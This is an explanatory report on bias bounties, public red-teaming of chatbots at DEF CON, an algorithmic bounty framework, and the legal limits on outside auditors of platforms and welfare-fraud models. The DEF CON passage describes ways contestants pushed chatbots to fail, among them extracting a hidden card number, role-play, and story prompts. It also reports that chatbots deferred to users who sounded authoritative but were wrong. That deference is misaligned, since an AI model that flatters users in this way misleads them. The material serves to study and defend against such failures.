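The British government and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both recommended bias bounties in official guidance. Yet when Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found only five programmes that paid outsiders to find and report bias in AI. Organisations in the United States ran all five, although the researchers searched only in English and might have missed others.

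| Organiser | Task | Who could enter | Length | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Find harms in an image-cropping model | Anyone with a HackerOne account | 1 week | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels faces | No known restrictions | About 6 weeks | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find bias in a chatbot's answers | The public in the US | About 6 weeks | $24,000 |
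| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Find bias in a customer's language model | Trusted security researchers | Customer decides | Depends on the bias |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three contests based on supplied data | Mostly anyone; adults only in one | 6 to 8 weeks each | $9,900 to $10,000 each |

The Department of Defense's contest tested an open-source language model. Entrants could only chat with it, and needed no coding skills. They looked for answers that favoured or disfavoured people because of traits such as age, sex or sexual orientation, in situations relevant to the department. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won the $9,000 first prize. He found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and often answered "yes, sir!" because it assumed that superior officers were men. The second and third prizes were $5,000 and $2,000, and everyone who passed the qualifying stage received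 $250. The department called this the first of two contests, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about the second.

Bias Buccaneers was a non-profit founded by people who had organised Twitter's contest. It gave entrants 15,000 computer-generated faces, only some labelled, and asked them to build a model that would guess each person's skin tone, gender and age group. The score depended partly on overall accuracy and partly on how evenly the model performed across groups. The Bias Buccaneers entry on OECD OPSI, a site about innovation in government, says companies and conferences had tentatively agreed to at least two more contests in 2023. Kucenko and colleagues found no sign of those contests and no published results from the first. The organisation's website no longer worked.

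Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Rumman Chowdhury, also supplied data rather than a model. In its first contest, beginners wrote prompts to make a language model produce falsehoods, stereotypes or misleading answers, and advanced entrants built programs to predict which prompts would succeed. In the second, run with a counterterrorism company, entrants trained programs to recognise extremist images and then tried to fool them. The third, with the Indian Forest Service, was about choosing sites for planting trees. Humane Intelligence announced these as the first of ten contests, with support from Google's charitable arm, and said it wanted to build a profession of people who assess algorithms. It published the winners' names, but Kucenko and colleagues' survey describes no bias that these contests uncovered in a deployed system.

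So only Twitter, the Department of Defense and Bugcrowd asked outsiders to look for bias in a particular model. Bugcrowd sells its programme as a private service, and Kucenko and colleagues could not tell whether its testers may publish anything. That leaves the Twitter and Department of Defense contests as the only two with public findings about a model. Halladay (2022) reported in *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* that some smaller companies were following Twitter's lead, but none of them appears in the survey.

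Companies had reasons not to offer bias bounties. Lance Eliot, an AI scientist cited by Kucenko and colleagues, pointed out that a bounty may look like an admission of bias, that checking reports takes a lot of work and that a serious finding might force a company to rebuild its model from scratch. Higher rewards might not help, because they could attract more people who search superficially and send in false reports.

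Most of the winners whose backgrounds Kucenko and colleagues could trace worked in AI, engineering or other quantitative fields. This is partly to be expected, because the contests ask people to build models. It also means the people most likely to suffer from a biased system had little part in judging it. Kucenko and colleagues also summarise *Bound by the Bounty*, an account of a workshop on bias bounties with queer participants. It adds that taking part can itself be harmful, because a participant may have to reveal their sexuality or read abusive material. The workshop's organisers concluded that bounties could not work well unless the affected communities owned them, since a company that runs its own has a conflict of interest and little incentive to use what it learns.

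### 2,244 people test chatbots at DEF CON

The largest public test of these years took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, the hacker conference where Twitter had announced its winners. It was a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and it covered far more than bias. The prizes were graphics cards instead of cash. Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and the conference's AI Village organised the event, and the White House was a sponsor. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the models' developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

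Each contestant had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Seven judges scored the results. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the chatbots and exchanged 164,208 messages, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. The three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500.

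The most popular task, with 2,350 conversations, was to make a chatbot reveal a hidden credit card number. Three tasks dealt directly with bias between groups of people. Contestants could try to make the model call some group less valuable than others (773 conversations), state a falsehood based on a stereotype (720), or answer similar questions about a minority and a majority inconsistently (191). Together these three drew just under 10 percent of all conversations, fewer than the credit card task alone. The last was the closest to a paired test, because contestants had to show the answers for both groups, and it was the least popular of all 21 tasks. This may be because a comparison takes more work than a single striking answer, and contestants had less than an hour.

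The judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42 percent. (The slides give 45 percent, which does not match their own counts.) Contestants submitted only the conversations in which they thought they had made a chatbot fail, so the acceptance rate is not the chatbots' failure rate. Accepted submissions made up about 15 percent of all conversations, but because contestants were trying to cause failures, that figure does not show how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use. One accepted conversation proves that a model can give a harmful answer. To show discrimination, an auditor usually also needs to know how often the model gives such answers about one group compared with another.

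In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), the White House said it expected data from the event to help show how well the companies' different safeguards had worked. The data turned out to be poorly suited to this. They did not record which company's model had produced each answer, according to the summary of the organisers' final report reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The systems were also not equivalent, since some were research models with little safety training and others had extra layers of protection.

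The final report could therefore describe the chatbots only as a group. The most successful tactics looked much like normal use, such as asking the model to play a role or write a story. Contestants who spoke with authority about a subject could often get the model to agree with them even when they were wrong. The report infers that ordinary people may do the same by accident when they mention their own views or personal details. Its authors, who describe the analysis as independent, included employees of Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested. The organisers' partners reviewed the report before publication.

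### From striking answers to general flaws

A year later the AI Village changed the task. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the 2024 event as less flashy and more procedural. All the participants tested the same model, using software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, and practised reporting its flaws. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a flaw counted only if developers had not already disclosed it in the model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. A single bad answer rarely contradicts a model card, so contestants had to look for more general failures.

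Bias contests continued on a similar scale after Kucenko and colleagues finished their search. Humane Intelligence's *Insights* page lists one on accessibility, which ran from 6 October to 7 November 2025. It was the last contest the organisation hosted itself, and the organisation then began moving the programme to Zindi, a platform for data science competitions. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) announced a $10,000 contest, scheduled for 28 August to 31 October 2026, on whether open digital maps leave out more roads and buildings in the American communities most exposed to heat, wildfire and drought.

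Entrants in that contest estimated the gaps in map coverage, and the organisers ranked them by how closely their estimates matched scores the organisers had already calculated. Each entry also received an automatic bias scorecard, but this did not affect the ranking. Most of the prize money rewarded accuracy, but one $500 prize was for the best discovery of a pattern that the automatic scoring had missed.

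In March 2026, GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, and Zindi announced a contest to find weaknesses in language models that are trained or used in Africa. Tech.africa's *GSMA and Zindi launch AI safety challenge to stress-test language models* (2026) notes that the continent has more than 2,000 languages and that many people switch languages as they speak.

### A claim that a computer can check

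Twitter's judges had to read every entry and weigh one kind of harm against another, which limits how many entries a contest can handle. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) proposed a way to avoid this limit in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*. Their scheme covers only one kind of bias, in which a model makes more errors than necessary about some group. This narrow scope lets a computer judge the entries, repair the model and calculate the rewards.

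Suppose a company has a model f that makes a prediction about each person x. An entrant submits a pair of programs, (g, h). The first, g, picks out a group, with g(x) = 1 if the person belongs to it and 0 if not. The second, h, makes its own predictions. The entrant claims that h makes fewer errors than f on people in the group. It may do worse than f on everyone else.

A rule for membership lets the company test the claim on people the entrant has never seen. Examples of the model's mistakes would be easier to send in, but anyone could pick out a few hundred mistakes by an imperfect model and call them a pattern. The company also needs h, which proves that improvement is possible, because some groups are hard for any model. A face recognition program will do badly on blurred photographs, for instance, and perhaps no other program could do better.

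Let μ be the group's share of the population and Δ the improvement, meaning f's error rate on the group minus h's. The company sets a threshold ε and accepts the claim if

μ × Δ ≥ ε

It then patches the model to use h for anyone in the group and still use f for everyone else.

This limits how many claims the company can ever accept. The overall error rate is an average over the people inside and outside the group:

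error before = μ × (f's error in the group) + (1 − μ) × (f's error outside it)

error after = μ × (h's error in the group) + (1 − μ) × (f's error outside it)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves μ × Δ, so each accepted claim lowers the overall error rate by at least ε. If the model starts with an error rate of E, after T accepted claims the rate is at most E − Tε. An error rate cannot be negative, so T is at most E/ε. Since E is at most 1, at most 1/ε claims can be accepted.

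Suppose ε = 0.01, and an entrant finds a group that makes up 5 percent of the population and cuts its error rate from 30 to 10 percent. Then μ × Δ = 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so the claim just qualifies. In a population of 100,000, the patch prevents 1,000 mistakes. If another entrant achieves the same improvement for a group that makes up 0.5 percent, then μ × Δ = 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.001, a tenth of the threshold, and the company rejects the claim. At this threshold the company could accept at most 100 claims, or 25 if the model started with an error rate of 25 percent.

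No improvement for the smaller group could have been large enough to qualify. Even if the model had been wrong about every member and h were right about all of them, μ × Δ would be only 0.005. In general, a group whose share of the population is smaller than ε can never produce an accepted claim on its own. The framework therefore favours large groups, as did Twitter's rubric, which the Algorithmic Justice League had criticised for this.

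Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest paying each entrant in proportion to μ × Δ, which would let a company calculate its maximum payout in advance. If it paid $1,000 for each percentage point off the overall error rate, a model that started at 25 percent could never cost it more than $25,000. Nobody could earn an unlimited sum by reporting many small problems, because every payment would require a reduction in the error rate.

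### Hidden test data

The derivation assumes that the company knows μ and Δ for the whole population. In practice it has only a sample, which it must keep hidden because an entrant who could see the test data could write an h that memorised the right answers.

Keeping the data secret is not enough if people can enter as often as they like, because each acceptance or rejection reveals a little about it. By making many small changes and keeping those the checker accepts, an entrant could eventually produce a pair that works on the sample but fails on everyone else. This can happen even when the entrant doesn't intend to cheat.

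Globus-Harris and colleagues limit the leak by telling entrants only whether the checker has accepted their claim. Because accepted claims are capped, very few of the thousands of answers can be "yes", which greatly reduces the number of possible sequences of answers. The hidden sample then needs to be large enough to accurately measure every claim that any of those sequences might prompt.

With a large enough sample, the measured value of μ × Δ will very likely be within ε/4 of the true value for every claim. The checker therefore accepts a claim when the measured value is at least 3ε/4. Any claim with a true value of ε or more will then pass, and any claim that passes will have a true value of at least ε/2. Each patch is guaranteed to lower the overall error by at least ε/2 instead of ε, so the cap on accepted claims doubles to 2/ε. With ε = 0.01, the threshold on the hidden data is 0.0075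 and the company could accept up to 200 claims.

The sample size that guarantees this is

n ≥ 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³

where U is the number of submissions and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Because of the logarithm, a programme can accept a great many submissions at little extra cost, and doubling U from 10,000 to 20,000 raises n by only about 5 percent. The threshold is much more expensive. For 10,000 submissions, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula asks for about 840 million hidden records, more than twice the population of the United States. Halving ε to protect smaller groups multiplies that by eight.

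The formula covers the worst case. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention more elaborate methods that would reduce the number by a factor of about ten in this example. A real contest might get by with far fewer records, but without the guarantee.

### Fixing one group without harming another

Groups overlap, so a patch for one group can undo the benefit of an earlier patch for another. Suppose the company has accepted a claim about women and then accepts one about people over 60. The model submitted with the second claim may do better for people over 60 as a whole but worse for the women among them, which would raise the error rate for women.

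To prevent this, the company keeps every earlier version of the model. After each patch, it checks whether any group helped by an earlier patch did better under an earlier version. If the difference is large enough, it adds a rule that sends members of that group back to the earlier version. This repair also lowers the overall error, so it counts as another accepted claim and the cap still holds.

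This method protects small groups only weakly, although Globus-Harris and colleagues present it as a way to avoid any conflict between groups. A repair has to pass the same test as any other claim, so a group's error rate can rise by as much as ε/μ above its best earlier level before the guarantee applies. For the group that made up 5 percent of the population, that is 0.01/0.05, or 20 percentage points. Later patches could undo the whole improvement that got the claim accepted without violating the guarantee.

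### Students try it out

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tried a simplified version in 2022 with 83 undergraduates in 36 teams. Each team worked separately on census records, and the software showed them their error rates on the test data, so there was no protection against overfitting. The table shows some of the 15 claims that one of the best teams used to lower its model's error.

| Group | Share of the data | Error before | Error after | μ × Δ |
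|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.4% | 28.7% | 17.3% | 0.059 |
| Women | 47.6% | 27.2% | 16.6% | 0.051 |
| Over 30 and working unpaid in a family business | 0.21% | 22.6% | 14.5% | 0.0002 |
| Estate agents and brokers | 0.82% | 31.5% | 29.1% | 0.0002 |
| People a program picked out from the model's errors | 0.09% | 56.0% | 32.0% | 0.0002 |

The first two claims together covered everyone, so in effect the team replaced a crude starting model with a better one, cutting the overall error from 28.0 to 17.0 percent. The other 13 claims together reduced it only to 16.7 percent, and each would have failed at ε = 0.01. But these later claims were the ones about specific groups of people whom the model had served badly.

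In 2023, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues ran a contest among teams working on a shared model (*Diversified Ensembling*, 2024). The contestants were 139 students in 45 teams, all from a university course on algorithmic fairness. They had just over a month to predict the annual incomes of people in the southern United States from 21 census items, such as age, occupation and disability. Of the 485,906 records, the students received 70 percent, and the organisers used 15 percent to check claims and kept the last 15 percent for a final test.

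The teams submitted 6,914 pairs, of which 20, from 11 teams, were accepted into the shared model. One team automated its search and submitted 3,137 pairs, creating a queue so long that other teams could not get theirs checked. The organisers now recommend a daily limit on submissions. They also had to run strangers' programs on their own computer, so they isolated the programs from the rest of the system and scanned them for malicious code.

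On the final test, the shared model's error was 17,010.49, against 17,012.32 for the best model that any team had built from its own submissions. The paper calls this squared error, but numbers of this size only make sense as the square root of the average squared error, in dollars. The shared model therefore won by $1.83, with a typical error of about $17,000 for people earning between nothing and $100,000.

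Globus-Harris and colleagues attribute this lead to the combination of several teams' work. Another possible reason is that the organisers started the shared model with a fairly accurate program of their own, while each team's model started as little more than a guess at the average income. On the records used to check claims, the shared model led by about $48, but almost all of that lead vanished on the fresh records. Most likely, some of the accepted claims fitted quirks of the checking data. Hidden data and limited feedback are supposed to control this danger, but in this contest the organisers told everyone how much each accepted claim reduced the error, as well as that it had passed.

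People did better than automated searches, which produced only three of the accepted claims. If claims accepted by the teams' own models are included, 25.8 percent of manual claims and 13.6 percent of automated ones succeeded. But this was a single contest among students, and Globus-Harris and colleagues draw no statistical conclusions from it.

The students' own judgement also misled them. Of the submissions that used sex to define a group, 96 percent chose women, and many of those that used race chose Black people. The students wrote that these groups might suffer from unequal pay, but unequal pay does not make a model inaccurate. If women in the data earn less than men, a model can learn this and predict their lower incomes correctly, leaving no error for a claim to reduce.

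Because of another mistake, no submission singled out people with hearing loss, who made up about 2.3 percent of the people in the data. Twenty-two teams sent in 95 submissions that used the census question about hearing difficulty, and every one selected people who could hear well. The census codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 2, so the students may have misread the codes.

### What the framework cannot find

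Even with perfect entrants, the framework would check every claim against the data the company already has. If the company had records from only a few deaf people, and those few were easy to predict, the model would seem to work well for deaf people generally. If it had none, no claim about deaf people could pass, because their measured share of the population would be zero. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the company's data as the main limitation. An entrant could bring new data, but the company would have no hidden records of the same kind to check it against.

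The information recorded about each person can also be inadequate. Suppose a lender uses only credit history to predict who will repay a loan, and many recent immigrants have none. Rent payments might predict well whether they will repay, but if the lender never recorded rent, no model can use it. The group's error rate stays high, and no claim to have improved predictions for it succeeds. If many people have searched for an improvement and failed, the company probably needs better data about that group rather than a better model.

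There is no such clue when the model predicts the wrong thing. The health-care program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined predicted patients' costs, and the hidden data would also have contained costs. An entrant who pointed out that Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated would have had nothing to submit, because a program that was better at predicting illness would have been less accurate on costs.

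The framework also tests only whether the model could do better for a group with the available data, not whether error rates are equal across groups. If no entrant could have predicted reoffending more accurately than COMPAS from the same records, the framework would have accepted no claim against COMPAS, and Black defendants' higher false positive rate would have remained.

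## What outside testers were allowed to do and see, 2016 to 2026

Most independent auditors have worked without the permission that a bias bounty gives. Websites' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and scraping, which are two of an auditor's main tools. In the United States, auditors who broke those terms also had to worry that doing so was a federal crime.

### When breaking a website's rules might be a crime

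The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers every computer connected to the internet, allows prison sentences of up to ten years and lets people who suffer losses sue. Congress meant it for hackers, but if a website's terms of service determine who is authorised, a researcher who breaks those terms by inventing a job seeker on LinkedIn also violates the Act.

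Christian Sandvig and colleagues had proposed testing online platforms for discrimination, as researchers had earlier tested landlords. In June 2016, Sandvig, three other academics and a non-profit journalism group sued to challenge the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A judge dismissed most of the suit in 2018 but let two of the academics, computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, continue with a free-speech claim.

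According to the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Sandvig v. Barr*, the plaintiffs wanted to post invented jobs on hiring sites, create profiles for invented job seekers and test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites' algorithms ranked them. Each profile and posting would state that it was not real. A résumé study could not include such a notice because employers would ignore the applications, but an audit of ranking software can, as long as every profile carries the same notice.

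The government replied that the two men faced no real threat of prosecution. But the head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section, who did not expect such a prosecution, testified that it was not "impossible". Mislove testified that he worried about exposing students to criminal charges.

In March 2020 the court ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act. The Act applies when someone gets past a real barrier, such as a password check. Terms of service are long, change often and give people poor warning of what they could be imprisoned for. Enforcing them as criminal law would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature". US courts also prefer the narrower reading of an ambiguous criminal statute.

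The judge found the research plan legal and therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. The ACLU of D.C., whose lawyers represented the researchers, points out in its account of *Sandvig v. Barr* that this was one judge's opinion and that no order stopped prosecutors from disagreeing with it. The lawyers therefore appealed despite having won. The court also left open whether a website could sue over a breach of its terms or withdraw one person's permission by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

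The appeal was still pending when the US Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a police database for a licence plate. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the Act. Under its "gates-up-or-down" approach, a person either can or cannot enter a part of a system, and entering an open part with a bad motive is not a crime under the Act. The majority warned that the government's broader reading could criminalize using a pseudonym on Facebook, and cited a brief about online civil-rights testing.

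The ACLU took this as confirmation of its victory and dropped the appeal. That reads slightly more into the ruling than the justices decided, because a footnote leaves open whether only technology can close a gate or whether a contract can too. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) sets out three ways to read the footnote:

- A contract might count if it puts certain information off limits altogether, but not if it only restricts what people may use the information for.
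- Courts might look mainly at technical barriers and use written rules to interpret them, for instance when a company shares a password and says who may use it.
- A cease-and-desist letter might be enough to close the gate to the person who receives it.

Under the first reading, a researcher could safely ignore a rule limiting a website to personal use, but perhaps not a rule barring outsiders from viewing certain pages. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, an article for the American Constitution Society, takes a more relaxed view. Its author, who uses and teaches these research methods, expects courts to interpret the gate narrowly.

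In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that removed most of the remaining danger of prosecution. Under the policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify federal charges (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). The policy also protects good-faith security research, but it defines this as work on security flaws, which a biased ranking usually is not. A later administration could replace the 2022 policy, which itself replaced one from 2014. The policy has no effect on civil lawsuits (JD Supra, *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy*).

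Contract law remains a larger threat to outside testers than computer-crime law. When LinkedIn tried to stop the data company hiQ from scraping public profiles, a federal appeals court found in 2022 that the scraping probably did not violate the computer-crime statute. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

Auditors in Europe had no clearer protection. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, use French law as their example and conclude that auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, if neither the law nor the platform has given them the right to audit.

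They also describe a tension between evidence that is easy to use in court and data that is safe to collect. Suppose a travel site claims to list flights by price. An auditor can prove the claim false with one search that lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one, and the search requires only airport names and dates. To test a job-matching service, the auditor might submit real people's résumés from the web, but a judge could refuse to consider the results because those people had not consented. Invented résumés avoid the privacy problem, but if the auditor uses them to build a model of how the service probably works, a court is likely to give that model little weight.

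### Volunteers' browsers and other people's data

Researchers can avoid fake accounts by asking real users to share what a platform shows them. In 2020 New York University's Ad Observatory asked Facebook users to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw, along with Facebook's explanation for showing each one. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021.

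Mike Clark, a director of product management, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames and links to profiles, including data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, and sent a formal letter that October. The researchers had also declined Facebook's offer of its own data on how advertisers had targeted people before the 2020 election.

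Facebook had good reason to be cautious. It had paid a $5 billion fine to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic used a personality quiz to harvest users' data. A platform that lets anyone who claims to be a researcher collect personal information can expect another such scandal.

But the argument didn't fit this project well. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself* replied that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose ads were already public. In a letter released by Senator Warner's office (2021), three US senators asked Facebook whether this was true. They added that independent researchers had checked the extension and found it collected nothing outside the ad frame.

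Clark had also written that Facebook acted in line with its privacy obligations under an FTC order. Two days after the ban, Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). By then, the company had acknowledged that the order did not require the ban.

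The data Facebook offered could not have replaced the extension either. According to the senators' letter, the data reportedly covered only the three months before the election and left out advertisements seen by fewer than 100 people, which are the kind an advertiser would run to show different messages to small groups. Auditors also need data from another source to check whether a company's archive is complete. In December 2019, days before a British general election, almost half the British advertisements in Facebook's public library disappeared.

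AlgorithmWatch had a dispute with Facebook over its research on Instagram. Starting in March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed AlgorithmWatch's browser add-on, which copied posts from their Instagram feeds. AlgorithmWatch concluded from these data that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people if their posts contained no text. Facebook denied both claims and called the research flawed, but did not list the flaws.

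In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its add-on broke the ban on automated data collection. It also argued that the project violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures posted by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data on arrival. Deletion would have limited any harm to those people, but it does not settle the legal question, since the GDPR counts both collecting and erasing data as processing. No court decided whether the research justified the processing.

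AlgorithmWatch says Facebook spoke of moving to "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the problem, and took this as a threat to sue. In a reply that Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* prints in full, Facebook denied making any such threat and said it had wanted the group to continue within Facebook's terms. AlgorithmWatch closed the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted its data because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars.

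### X sues over a report on hate speech

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had reported an increase in antisemitic and anti-Muslim posts after Elon Musk bought the company. CCDH's reports counted posts and did not test an algorithm, but they relied on scraping, so the case matters to auditors too.

X accused CCDH of improperly accessing data and selecting posts to make the platform look "overwhelmed with harmful content", according to The Nightly's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Nayar writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in court. YubaNet reported that X blamed CCDH for "tens of millions of dollars" in lost advertising.

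Those losses came from advertisers who read the reports, since scraping alone would have cost X very little. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight Institute and other free-speech groups had argued to the court that a company should not be able to use its terms of service to recover money for damage to its reputation (Knight Institute, *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*). Two months later X lost another scraping suit, partly on copyright grounds (Techdirt, *Musk's ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit*, 2024).

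X appealed the CCDH ruling. The appeal was argued on 30 September 2026 and awaits a decision, according to the Knight Institute's page on *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges seemed sceptical of X, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that a non-profit could be liable for publishing true information. Even if CCDH wins, it will have spent more than three years defending its research.

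### A right to data in the European Union

Even where a court protects scraping, auditors can collect only what a platform chooses to display. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data through two routes.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation, such as a university |
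| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| Typical data | Posts and the number of people who reacted to them | What individual users saw, how advertisements were targeted, results of tests on new features |

On either route, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. They must also study "systemic risks" to people in the EU, which include discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. Researchers who receive non-public data must make their results free for anyone to read.

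Applicants for non-public data can send their proposal to the regulator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, often makes the final decision, because many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters there. If it approves the researchers, it orders the platform to supply the data. The platform then has 15 days to object that it does not have the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

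These rules could make a considerable difference to studies like the one described earlier. Imana and colleagues had to infer the sex of the people who saw job advertisements from voter records, and could not do so for many views on LinkedIn. The Act covers LinkedIn, so a European researcher could ask it for counts of views by sex and the predictions its software used to choose the audience.

Researchers could not request non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. By then they had been able to request public data for about two years, and the European Commission had begun to act on their complaints. That October it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to apply for public data, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable results. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the Act. One of the three reasons was that X obstructed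 researchers' access, partly through terms of service that forbade eligible researchers to scrape public data, the same kind of clause X had used against CCDH in California.

Hartmann and colleagues want journalists and campaign groups to have wider access under the EU's Digital Services Act, and warn that companies could use their market power against outside auditors. They also point out that the EU's AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to data or models, even for systems it classes as high-risk. An academic can therefore use European law to request data about Instagram's feed, but not about a program that a city uses to decide whose welfare payments to investigate. New York City's law on hiring software requires an audit but gives outsiders no access.

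### Inside two cities' welfare-fraud models

Journalists have obtained such programs by other means. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, spent about two years asking European authorities for the algorithms they used to look for welfare fraud. Most refused, often saying that publication would help people cheat. Rotterdam, the exception, released its code and, when faced with possible legal action under public records laws, the finished model too. Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED* published their findings in March 2023.

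From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used the model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and help choose whom to investigate. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. The consulting firm Accenture built the original version by training it on 12,707 past investigations. It added up the results of 500 decision trees to produce a risk score. Each tree is a series of questions, with later questions depending on earlier answers.

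The reporters had the model on their own computers, so they could run as many tests as they liked without creating an account or breaking any terms of service. They found that being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Anyone able to query the system could also have found these patterns with enough queries and realistic data.

The code showed that the software recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment about a person, not what the comment said. A note that someone showed a desire to get results therefore had the same effect on the score as a note that the person showed none. This was much harder to discover from outside, because an auditor without the code might have found that comments changed the score but would probably have assumed that their content mattered.

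The training data covered only people the city had already investigated, some of them because officials had found them suspicious, so the model could learn whom officials used to suspect as well as who broke the rules. Experts who reviewed the model for the reporters judged its predictions little better than random selection. Rotterdam had stopped using it in 2021, after the city's own audit office warned of possible bias.

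Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model and cooperated with the journalists who examined it. Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their account in June 2025. The city's program, Smart Check, was supposed to identify welfare applications that needed a closer look. It used only 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and past benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Its designers also chose a type of model that shows how much each item contributes to a score.

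The first version left out nationality, but in the city's tests it still wrongly flagged people with a non-Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people. The city's staff then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less to bring the groups' error rates closer together, which largely worked on the old data.

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often than others. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the project. An auditor with white-box access and all the training data, but not the pilot results, would have seen the reweighted model pass the city's fairness tests. The pilot covered only a few months of applications, so it is stronger evidence that the correction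 failed to carry over to real applications than that the model was reliably biased against Dutch people or women.

Both investigations depended on records from public authorities. Records laws generally do not apply to private employers or banks, and a city that buys its software may have agreed to keep the supplier's information secret. ProPublica investigated COMPAS in a state with strong records laws but still got only the software's scores.

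### Promises not to sue or ban

Researchers who study commercial AI systems have few such rights, so some have asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for research on generative AI, which produces text or images. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

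The proposal combines a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to take researchers to court, with a technical safe harbour, which protects their accounts. It includes both because researchers can lose access without any legal action. To find out whether a chatbot will write racist abuse, for example, a researcher has to ask it to, and the company's automated filters may treat the request as misuse and close the account.

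Companies object that people who want to misuse a system will claim to be researchers. Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the legal promise would cover only people who had followed the company's published rules for reporting flaws, so someone who used a dangerous answer to cause harm would lose protection. To protect researchers' accounts, a company could let universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues preferred outside vetting because a company that chooses its own testers can choose friendly ones. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing promise for security researchers to cover research on flaws in its models, but such company promises mostly dealt with lawsuits and did not cover account bans.

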